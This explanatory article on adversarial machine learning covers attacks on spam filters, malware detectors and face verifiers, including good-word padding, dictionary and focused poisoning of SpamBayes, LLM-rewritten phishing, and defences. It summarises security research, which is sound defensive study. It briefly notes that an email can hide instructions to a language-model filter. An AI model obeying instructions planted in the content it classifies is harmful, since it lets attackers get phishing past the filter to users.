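# Spam Filtering, Malware Detection and Biometric Recognition Against Adversaries Who Manipulate the Input

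## What pattern recognition assumes and what an adversary changes

Pattern recognition is the branch of computing that uses programs called classifiers to sort inputs into classes, such as scanned digits into 0 to 9 or emails into spam and legitimate mail. In most uses, the people who supply the inputs either ignore the classifier or want it to be right. But spam filters, malware detectors (malware is harmful software, such as viruses and ransomware) and biometric systems (which recognise people by face, fingerprint or voice) also receive inputs from people who profit when the classifier is wrong, and who can keep changing the input until it is.

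The study of this problem is called adversarial machine learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004 and note earlier experiments on artificial fingerprints. Many papers date it to 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool image-recognition networks, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception.

### How a classifier is built

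A designer starts with labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct class someone has already decided. Getting the labels is often the hardest part. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled data on 3.2 million files for training and testing malware detectors. They took the labels from VirusTotal, which runs about 70 antivirus products on each file that users submit. A file counted as malicious if at least five products without known business ties flagged it, and as benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance. The team discarded the files in between.

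The learning algorithm works on measurements of the input, called features. For Windows programs, *RawMal-TF* (2025) lists the usual ones: timestamps and the number of sections in the file, how often each byte value occurs, readable strings such as web addresses, and the names of the system functions the program calls. EMBER2024 turns each file into 2,568 numeric features without running it.

From the features the classifier computes a score. Naive Bayes, the simple method that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed for spam, adds up the evidence feature by feature:

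score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over features of log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. A word that occurs twenty times as often in spam as in legitimate mail adds 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) to the score, and a word ten times as common in spam adds 2.3. An email containing both words scores 5.3.

The threshold is the score at which the decision changes, and it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false positive is a legitimate email or file that the classifier flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious one that it lets through. If losing a legitimate email does a hundred times the harm of delivering a spam email, the filter should flag a message only when the odds of spam exceed 100 to 1, which puts the threshold at 4.6. The email with both words therefore goes to the junk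 folder, but it would reach the inbox with only the first word.

Finally, the designer tests the classifier on labelled examples held back from training and counts the errors. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it detected 94.48% of the malicious files.

### The same-distribution assumption

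If a classifier errs on 1% of the held-out files, the designer infers that it will err on about 1% of the files it classifies next. This inference is good only if both sets of files come from the same population, with the same share of malicious files and the same feature frequencies within each class. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) calls this the stationarity assumption, meaning that one probability distribution generates the training data, the test data and everything the classifier processes in operation. The common test procedures cannot check this assumption. Cross-validation, for instance, repeatedly splits one collection into training and test parts, so the two parts resemble each other by construction.

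The assumption can mislead even without an attacker. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained Android malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones. When the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores, a detector using the Drebin feature set found 96.4% of them. When they also came from Google's store, it found 84.6%. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of eleven apps were harmless. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards "harmless". The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and this raised its test score because the held-out apps were split between stores in the same way as the training apps.

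Joyce and colleagues guarded against one form of this error by testing only on files newer than the training data. Their test is still easier than real use in two ways. It leaves out the files on which the antivirus products disagreed, and Arp and colleagues count removing uncertain cases from test data as a bias in itself. Also, nobody who wrote a file in those last 12 weeks had encountered the classifier.

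### Three systems and the people who feed them

A spam filter takes in an email (headers, text, links, attachments) and either delivers it or sets it aside. The spammer writes nearly all of the email. A false negative puts his advertisement or fraud in front of a reader, which is his goal. But Dalvi and colleagues observe that he will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

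A malware detector examines a file and allows or blocks it. The attacker is the program's author, who can choose the file's contents almost byte by byte, and a false negative lets his code run on the victim's machine. He is more constrained than the spammer, whose sales pitch is still readable when misspelt. Changing the wrong bytes in a program may crash it, so every alteration has to leave the harmful function working.

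A biometric verifier checks a claim of identity ("I am this account holder") against a sensor reading. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, describe a simple face verifier that averages five photographs of the rightful user into a stored template, computes how similar a new image is to the template, and accepts the claim if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Its false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts it accepts, and its genuine acceptance rate is the share of rightful users' attempts it accepts. An impostor controls what he shows the sensor, such as his own face or a printed picture of the victim's. A false acceptance gives him access to whatever the victim's identity opens, such as a bank account or a locked door.

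A watch-list search uses much the same comparison, but here the attacker wants to avoid a match. Nobody claims an identity. The system compares a passer-by's face, captured by a camera, with every face on a list of wanted people and raises an alarm if any score is high enough. A wanted man only has to stop resembling his own entry, which is usually easier than resembling someone else. In 2013 Roli and colleagues thought that a hat or a pair of glasses would often be enough against the systems of that time. Lowering the threshold helps an impostor at a verifier but makes a watch list harder to evade, so an error rate measured for one use does not carry over to the other.

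### Change that depends on the classifier

Data change even when nobody means any harm. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes gets worse over the years as pens change, schools teach different letter shapes, and people who learned to write abroad cross their sevens. The post office collects fresh samples and retrains the machine, and that fix lasts for some years. No writer shapes a 7 to exploit the machine's weak points, because the writer wants the letter to arrive.

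Change over time in the data that a classifier meets, whatever the cause, has the name concept drift, and there are learning methods that allow for it. Dalvi and colleagues argued that such methods do not solve the spam problem. They let the data change with time, but they do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". In their notation the classifier is C and the adversary turns each malicious input x into A(x), where the best choice of A depends on C. Innocent inputs stay as they were. (They went on to treat the contest as a game between two players with costs.)

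This has two consequences that don't arise in the postcode case. First, retraining causes further change, because a new C prompts a new A. Second, the change is concentrated in the features that the classifier gives weight to and the attacker can easily alter, so a feature that did well in the held-out test may be the first to lose its value.

The two kinds of change are hard to separate in real data, but results from Joyce and colleagues give some sense of the difference. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a classifier catches every malicious file without a false alarm. It was 0.997 across the 12 later weeks as a whole, so several weeks of ordinary turnover did little damage. It was 0.899 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, and 0.572 on 6,315 files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had at first missed. The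 first figure is not comparable with the other two, because this measure falls when malicious files are rarer. They made up half of the full test, but only 1% of the new-family test and 2% of the test on initially undetected files. The initially undetected files scored far worse than those from new families despite this slight advantage, so files that existing products miss seem to be harder to detect than files that are only new. The data do not show whether malware writers had tuned the missed files against those products.

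### Evasion, poisoning and the threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks on a finished classifier from attacks on its training.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, while the classifier itself stays the same. In the toy spam filter above, the threshold was 4.6 and the email scored 5.3. Adding one word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam subtracts 2.3, so the email scores 3.0 and passes.

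Poisoning means corrupting the data used to train or update a classifier. The attacker inserts or alters training examples, and the damage appears later, in decisions about other inputs. The risk extends beyond the designer's original training data because many systems keep learning in use. For example, a spam filter that retrains on each week's mail learns partly from messages that spammers wrote.

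Whether either attack is feasible depends on who the attacker is. A threat model sets this out in three parts.

The attacker's goal may be to get one particular message delivered, or as many as possible. He may also want to cause so many false positives that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system. Some attackers want information, such as the stored face of an enrolled user.

An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the final parameters. Testers often assume that the attacker knows all of these (a white-box attack), because this gives the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the inside of the system. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone starts with no knowledge. Even an outsider knows what the system is for and must have some idea of what it measures. For example, adding code that never executes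 can mislead a malware detector that analyzes the file, but it has no effect on one that monitors the program as it runs.

Capability is what the attacker can change or reach. It includes whether he can alter the training data or only his own inputs, which features he can change without breaking the spam or malware, and whether he has query access, meaning he can submit inputs and see the answers. Query access can make up for much of the knowledge he lacks, since he can try a change and see the result.

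Researchers have often failed to state a threat model. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning from leading security conferences and judged the threat model at least partly inadequate in more than half. Without a threat model, a claim that a classifier is secure has no definite meaning, and a designer has no basis for simulating attacks before release.

### Why the defender cannot simply lower the threshold

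If attackers push their scores down to just under the threshold, lowering it to catch them would also flag too many innocent inputs.

If a detector scans 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and catches 99% of the malicious files with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false alarms from the 999,900 harmless files. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, even though most people would call this detector excellent. Lowering the threshold to catch the one file it missed might raise the false-positive rate to 1%, which would add about 9,000 false alarms for one more true alarm. For even half the alarms to be real at 99% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

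The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a detector without considering how rare its target is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated its effect on programs that watch computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson admitted that his intrusion figures were guesses, but the result does not depend on their exact values. He also expected that a security officer with other duties would soon learn to ignore the alarms altogether.

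This is why a test on equal numbers of good and bad files can make a detector look better than it would be in use. The EMBER2024 classifier detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, which for the million files above would mean 94 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need false-positive rates below 0.1%. The defender therefore has little room to lower the detection threshold. An attacker only needs a file that scores just below it, and a defender who lowers the threshold to catch that file also flags every harmless program that scores between the old setting and the new one.

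## Spam filters and the words spammers add

Naive Bayes was the standard method of spam filtering when spammers began to pad their messages with innocent words, and filters built on it are still in use. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) describes one such open-source filter, SpamAssassin, as widely adopted.

### Why added words work

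A naive Bayes filter calculates the amount each word adds to the score, called the word's log-odds, from word counts in the training mail. A word that occurs in 6% of legitimate emails and 4% of spam adds the natural logarithm of 4/6, or about -0.4.

The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, every word occurs independently of the others. This is false of real language but does little harm with ordinary mail. It matters more against a spammer, who can add a paragraph about gardening below an advertisement for pills. The filter does not account for how rarely the two appear together, so each gardening word counts fully in the email's favour.

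Suppose a filter gives a spam message a score of +4 against a threshold of 0, and the spammer knows some "good words" that each lower the score by 0.4. Adding ten of them brings the score to exactly 0, and an eleventh takes it below the threshold. The spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and put the added words underneath it, where readers can ignore them.

If the filter then retrains on mail that includes the padded spam, it counts the good words in a larger share of spam. In the example, the word's contribution shrinks from -0.4 to -0.1 when the share of spam containing it rises from 4% to just 5.4%. The spammer then needs forty-one words instead of eleven, unless he finds new ones that still contribute -0.4.

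### A game with costs on both sides

Dalvi and colleagues worked out in 2004 how a filter should behave if it expects this. In their spam experiments, the filter gains 1 point for every email it classifies correctly and loses 1 for every spam email it delivers. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate email, depending on the version of the game. The general theory also deducts points for measuring features, but for email this deduction is close to zero. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets through and loses points for each change he makes. In the simplest version he loses 1 point per added word, so he will add at most twenty.

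The spammer looks for the cheapest disguise that works:

minimise the sum of W(i) over the changes made, subject to: sum of D(i) ≥ gap

Here W(i) is the cost of change i, D(i) is the amount by which it lowers the score, and the gap is the email's distance above the threshold. When all words cost the same, the spammer adds them in order, starting with the most negative log-odds, until the email passes. The choice is harder when costs differ, for instance when a word's cost is proportional to its length. It then resembles packing a bag with items of different weights and values, a problem for which no known method is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores, which makes the search fast and allows any desired level of precision. If even the lowest-cost disguise costs more than it would earn, the spammer sends the email unchanged.

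The filter's best response is to ask, for each email that arrives, which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly this one:

P(email | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would send in this form

The probability of the email given that it is legitimate does not change, since nobody disguises legitimate mail. An email just under the threshold becomes suspicious if removing any one of its innocent words would put it over, because a spammer who adds no more words than he needs produces emails like that. But an email that looks like undisguised spam may well be legitimate if a spammer could easily have disguised it, since he would have done so.

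Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails that the list had received. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate email set at 10, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam emails. It missed all 481 once the spammer could add words. A filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate emails, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam emails and the redesigned filter missed 164.

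These laboratory results depend on generous assumptions about what each side knows. The spammer is assumed to know every weight in the filter but to believe that it has not been adjusted to counter him, while the filter's designer is assumed to know exactly how he chooses words to disguise his emails. A spammer who settled for second-best words might produce emails that the filter was not designed to catch. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that neither side would have full knowledge in practice, though they thought each could make a rough guess.

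The main experiment also allows each side only one move. When the game continued for more rounds, it never settled. Words that the spammer used in one round counted against him in the next, so he dropped them. The filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam, and he used them again. The prepared filter did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but its results kept alternating between two levels.

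### What a spammer can learn from outside

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek considered the full-knowledge assumption unrealistic, and in two 2005 studies they measured how much a spammer could find out for himself. They trained two filters, neither of which was the one Hotmail ran, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights, but its training sets all the weights together so that the total separates spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. When they set both thresholds to block 10% of legitimate mail (a high rate, which they attributed partly to labelling mistakes), the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

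In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The table gives ranges because the estimates varied with the collection of English text used to choose the words.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | score gets worse | score gets worse |
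| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words far more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First useful words found by test messages | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Best words found by test messages | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The first three methods don't require the spammer to query the filter. The spammer could make a list of words to add by comparing published word counts with an archive of spam, and 112 words from that list were enough against naive Bayes. But the text collection whose word counts worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, and the spammer could not tell which collection to use without feedback.

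A spammer with query access sends test messages to an account that the filter protects and sees which ones arrive. He starts from a message that the filter only just counts as spam, so any single word that gets it through when added must be a good one. Finding the best words takes many more tests. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer with 10 million emails to deliver, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

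The more accurate filter was easier to beat by adding words, because it gave some innocent words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a preference for smaller weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

The other study, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), searched for the fewest word changes that would get a given spam email past a filter. Its program starts from a legitimate email and moves it towards the spam message, keeping each step after which the email still passes. It also tries to replace two changes to the spam with one. If every changed word counts the same, this search provably ends with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. In practice, it came within 17% of the minimum in more than half the runs. The median was 23 changed words against naive Bayes and 10 against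 maximum entropy, after 261,000 and 119,000 queries to the filter. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 and raised the changes to 34 and 12. A spammer can therefore learn enough about a filter to get past it with few changes, without learning most of its weights.

Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. Adding good words found by querying the filters got between 63% and almost 100% of previously blocked spam past the original filters. After retraining on 5,000 newer messages, whose spam contained such words, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Lowd and Meek did not report a new search for good words against the retrained filters, and said they hoped defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

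### Tests in which added words failed

Other people who tried padding at the time got much less from it. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions on the subject followed commercial interest: companies selling other kinds of filter said that added words beat Bayesian filters, and a company selling a Bayesian one said that they didn't. (The "poisoning" of his title is mostly evasion. Corrupting what a filter learns, as researchers later did to the open-source filter SpamBayes, is a different attack.)

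In a 2004 test, he added random words to a short spam message and sent it through POPFile, a filter trained on its user's own mail. Only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. He also reviewed a study from the same year by Wittel and Wu, who found that neither random nor common words got spam past the filter CRM-114, but that 100 random words or 50 common ones were enough to get it past SpamBayes. Critics objected that Wittel and Wu's test emails had almost no header information (the technical lines that record a message's sender and route), which most Bayesian filters also use as evidence.

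The studies conflict less than they seem to. Random words also failed for Lowd and Meek, because by 2004 so much spam contained them that an average dictionary word was weak evidence of spam. Common words lowered the spam score, but a spammer needed so many that they were of little use. Carefully chosen text worked better. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, summarise experiments by Webb and colleagues, who mixed spam with portions of legitimate emails. The accuracy of four filters fell from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%.

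The effect of added words also depends on whose mail trained the filter. Paul Graham, an early promoter of Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of a user's friends and terms from the user's work, which a spammer cannot guess. His reasoning is good for a filter trained by one person, but Lowd and Meek's filters used one set of weights for many users, so a word that worked for one recipient worked for all.

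Graham-Cumming found words that got spam past a single user's filter, but he needed 10,000 spam emails and a hidden remote image to detect when one was opened. Blocking remote images prevents this detection. He concluded that defenders should deny spammers all feedback, but that is harder for a large webmail provider, where a spammer can open an account and email himself.

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a filter that splits an email into parts, scores each part, and flags the whole email if any part looks like spam. Innocent words in one part then no longer offset spam in another. In their laboratory tests, this filter withstood added good words better than ordinary filters did. The simplest version cuts the email in half, and they conceded that a spammer could get around it by changing where the added words go. Their other versions ignore word position. One sorts the words by how spammy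 they are, and two compare the email's words as a whole with an average of known spam and an average of known legitimate mail.

### Image spam

A spammer can also send a message with no words that the filter can count. Spammers tried this, and the back-and-forth with filter designers that followed is well documented. Roli and colleagues give the order of events.

Spammers put the sales message in an attached picture so that filters that analysed text would not detect it. They sent huge volumes of such mail in 2006 and 2007. Defenders stored signatures (short codes computed from an image) of known spam pictures and blocked further copies. They also used optical character recognition to extract the text and pass it to the ordinary filter.

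Spammers then added random noise to the pictures. The noise made each copy slightly different, so a stored signature no longer matched, and it confused character recognition while leaving the message readable to people. Researchers responded by training classifiers on visual features of the whole picture to distinguish spam images from those attached to ordinary mail without reading the text.

Image spam then declined, but the reason is disputed. The countermeasures may have deterred spammers, or image spam may have become too expensive, since images take time to generate and far more bandwidth to send than text. These explanations overlap, because countermeasures that force a spammer to make a different noisy image for every recipient also raise the cost of each email. Roli and colleagues give no figures for volume or cost that could settle the question, so the decline is weak evidence that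 the last set of classifiers worked.

### Disguised spellings

Misspelling an incriminating word is easier than putting it in a picture. A filter that wasn't trained on "che4p" gives it no weight, so the word "cheap" no longer adds to the message's spam score. Once retrained, the filter treats "che4p" as strong evidence of spam, because hardly any legitimate email contains it. But if each letter of a six-letter word has four look-alikes, the word can be written in 5^6 = 15,625 ways, and a filter that counts whole words has to learn each one separately.

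Defenders therefore try to make the classifier treat the variants alike. Google uses RETVec in Gmail, which converts text into numbers and is meant to give a word and its disguised spellings similar values. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, instead ran a spelling corrector over each email and split words that the sender had run together, before passing the text to their laboratory classifiers. They report 94.26% accuracy on emails dated later than the training data.

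That figure may overstate how well the classifier recognises phishing. Legitimate emails made up 83% of the test, so a program that passed everything would have scored 83%. The legitimate emails also all came from the energy company Enron and were written in 2002 or earlier, while the phishing emails (messages made to look as if they come from a bank or an employer, to obtain passwords or money) dated from 2015 or later. The classifier may partly have learned to tell the two periods apart, much as the Android detector in Arp and colleagues' experiment had learned to tell app stores apart.

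Large language models (LLMs), whose training text contains many odd spellings, can recognise when a word has been deliberately disguised. In a test described in *ChatSpamDetector* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 examined an email whose sender had written "Blockchain.com" with accented letters. It identified the imitation and described the special characters as an attempt to get past spam filters.

### Rewriting by language models

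Language models also help attackers, who can use them to rewrite a whole message in the style of ordinary business mail. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) found that phishing emails written by language models shared more of their wording with legitimate mail than older phishing emails did. If a filter adds up a score for each word, such a rewrite removes words that raise the spam score and adds words that lower it.

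Most studies of this have used only laboratory classifiers, but Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, also tested filters in daily use. They had GPT-4o rewrite the subject and text, but not the sender's details, of 600 phishing emails from a public collection. They did this once with instructions only and once with three examples of successful rewrites they had prepared. Then they sent the emails to Gmail accounts and ran them through SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint. The table shows how many phishing emails out of 600 each filter missed.

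| Filter | Original | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes (laboratory) | 33 | 82 | 182 |

Gmail's miss rate rose from about 2% to nearly 20%, and the laboratory naive Bayes filter's ended at 30%. The deployed filters did better than the laboratory filter, but they also got worse. On a second collection of 400 fraud emails, Gmail missed 4 of the originals and about 50 of each kind of rewrite, so the prepared examples did not always help.

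The test usefully isolates the effect of wording, but it doesn't predict what a real campaign would achieve. A few hundred emails from researchers do not have the sending history of a spammer's bulk mail. Afane and colleagues also did not measure whether people would still fall for the emails after rewriting had removed the urgency, deadlines and sums of money. If fewer recipients responded, the disguise would have a drawback for the spammer of the kind that Dalvi and colleagues included in their game.

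Language models used as detectors were also vulnerable. A GPT-4 model at first missed 1 in 400 of the fraud emails, then 28 in 400, and then 35 in 400. Retraining on rewritten emails again helped, making laboratory classifiers 10% to 13% more accurate on other rewritten emails.

Newer models may be harder to confuse by rephrasing alone. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used a language model to produce six variants of each of 3,300 real emails and had two others sort them into phishing, spam and valid mail. Qwen-2.5-72B did worse on the variants than on the originals, while the more recent Gemini-3.1-Pro did the same or up to two percentage points better. The variants changed the emails' length and the organisations they named but were not designed to evade a filter, so this was a milder test than Afane and colleagues'. Spammers can also attack a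 filter that uses a language model by hiding instructions to the model in the email, which would not work against naive Bayes.

### What the sender cannot rewrite

An early study of the method, *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, pointed out that a message is spam because it is mailed blindly to masses of people, whatever it says. An email provider can look for signs of this mass mailing, most of which are harder for a spammer to change than the words in the message.

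Sender authentication checks whether an email comes from the domain it claims (the part of the address after the @). It commonly uses three standards. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending machine is on it. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each email with a secret key, and the receiver verifies the signature with a public key the domain publishes. DMARC checks that a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

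Reputation is the receiving provider's record of how much mail a domain or server has sent, for how long, and how often readers have complained. Spammers cannot edit this record because the provider keeps it. They can buy a new domain, but it starts without a history, and a bulk mailing soon gives it a bad reputation.

In the terms of the 2004 game, a spammer can add a word with almost no penalty, while signing as someone else's bank without the bank's key is practically impossible. Lowd and Meek's experiments show a small sign of this difference. In 16.3% of the reverse-engineering runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the program could not start because it could change only words in the body of the email. Lowd and Meek explained that other features influenced the result too strongly, though they expected a real spammer to get round some of these by altering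 the subject line and other easily guessed details.

Authentication shows which domain sent an email but not whether the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles a bank's and authenticate it correctly, or break into a real customer's account and use its good reputation until someone notices.

Toth and colleagues tested how much such information helps language models. When Qwen was given the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text, the number of phishing emails it misclassified as valid fell from 1,190 to 882, and Gemini's fell from 33 to 13. But the same information lowered Qwen's spam detection rate from 25% to 19% and Gemini's from 29% to 25%. Both results partly reflect how the team built the data. They had a language model fill in many of the missing details, requiring phishing to come from deceptive domains (on the assumption that SPF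 would catch misuse of real ones) but allowing spam to come from real companies' domains. Much everyday spam does come from such companies, and their mail passes every authentication check.

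## Corrupting the data a system learns from

Lowd and Meek found that retraining was the only effective defence against added good words. Retraining works because the filter learns from the emails that spammers send, but this also means a spammer can send emails just to influence the filter's next version. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their attacker has no access to the filter or the labels. He sends emails, the victim correctly labels them as spam, and training on them makes the filter worse at recognising legitimate mail.

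### How a correctly labelled email does harm

SpamBayes gives each word in its training mail a score between 0 and 1:

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

A word that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that occurs only in spam scores 1. A small correction keeps words that are rare in the training mail from getting extreme scores. To classify an email, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. An email that scores up to 0.15 overall counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything between is "unsure". Some mail programs move unsure emails to a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox.

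The attacker's email is a long list of innocent words. When the filter trains on it as spam, it counts one more spam email containing each of those words. The table shows how 101 such emails affect four words, using invented counts for a training set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails. The calculation leaves out the correction for rare words.

| Word | Legitimate emails with it | Spam emails with it | Score before | Score after |
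|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 4,500 | 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| "meeting" | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| "invoice" | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| a technical term from the victim's work | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

The most common word's score does not change, because most spam already contained that word. The technical term changes from the best possible sign of legitimate mail to a strong sign of spam. Paul Graham had argued that terms like this protect a personal filter because a spammer cannot guess them, but an attacker who sends a whole dictionary doesn't need to guess them, as long as the dictionary contains them.

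### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation pools its users' mail and retrains SpamBayes on it regularly, perhaps every week. The attacker needs to know only the language of the victim's mail. He controls the body of his emails but not the headers. In one version of the attack, each email contained all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. In another, it contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, where people use slang and misspellings that the dictionary lacks.

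Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the Enron company's mail. After they added 101 emails made up of words from Usenet, or 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. They judged it unusable at that point, since its user would have to search the other folders for real mail. A spammer can profit from the attack because a victim who searches those folders or switches the filter off will see the advertisements. Attack emails made up of words from a spelling dictionary did less damage.

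The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so most of the text the filter learned from was the attacker's. A rule against training on very long emails would stop this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such a rule, perhaps by sending only the most frequent words, but they did not test how much damage shorter emails would do.

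### The focused attack

In a focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who does not want a customer to see a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival company, its products and its employees, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. These emails can be much shorter than ones that contain a whole dictionary, and they need not affect the customer's other mail, so the customer may never notice the attack.

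The attacker has to know roughly what the target email will contain. To measure how much he needs to know, the team picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and let him guess each word with a fixed probability. The inbox held 5,000 emails, half of them spam, and the attacker sent 300 more. When he guessed 30% of the words, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets as spam or unsure. With good information about the target, he could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. The attack was less effective with fewer emails. When he sent 100 and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

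An attacker with only partial knowledge can still be effective because of how the scores change. When he guesses a word correctly, its spam score rises a lot. When he misses a word, its score falls slightly, since each attack email is one more spam email without it. Wrong guesses do not weaken the attack, because adding one word does not change the score of any other. The dictionary attack is the extreme case, in which the attacker has no knowledge to narrow his guesses and so includes every word.

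In their experiment, Nelson and colleagues did not consider a victim who inspects and removes attack emails. Someone who looked through the training mail might well notice 300 spam emails about the same company.

### Two defences and their costs

The team's better defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it. It trains one filter on 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, then compares their errors on 50 further emails. It does this five times with different samples and discards the candidate if adding it increases errors too much on average.

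RONI caught every dictionary email and discarded none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam email reduced it by 4.4. But the team chose the cutoff from these same results, so a larger test might show some overlap between the two kinds of email. The method also adds at least five small training runs for every email the filter might learn from, which would be a heavy load for a large provider.

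Nelson and colleagues found that the Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defense could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. RONI measures how much a training email harms the filter's classification of emails the victim already has, but a focused attack targets an email that has not arrived yet.

The other defence left the poisoned word scores alone and changed the thresholds. An attack that raises the scores of all mail may still leave spam scoring higher than legitimate mail, so new thresholds could separate them again. The filter trained on half of its mail and used the other half to choose the thresholds. Under the dictionary attack, it never classified legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. However, it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set, so the user would have to sort out the spam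 himself.

### False reports from webmail users

Every label in the SpamBayes experiments was correct. Large webmail providers, however, get many of their labels from users who click "report spam" or "not spam", so anyone with enough accounts can supply false ones. An attacker who does this usually wants the filter to learn to accept his spam, which is the opposite of the error sought in the SpamBayes experiments.

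*The War Against Spam*, a 2007 Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explained that Gmail's learning relied heavily on users' "spam" and "not spam" reports. Many users never reported anything, and many rarely checked their spam folder for legitimate mail. If a group sends thousands of false "not spam" reports, there may therefore be few honest ones to contradict them.

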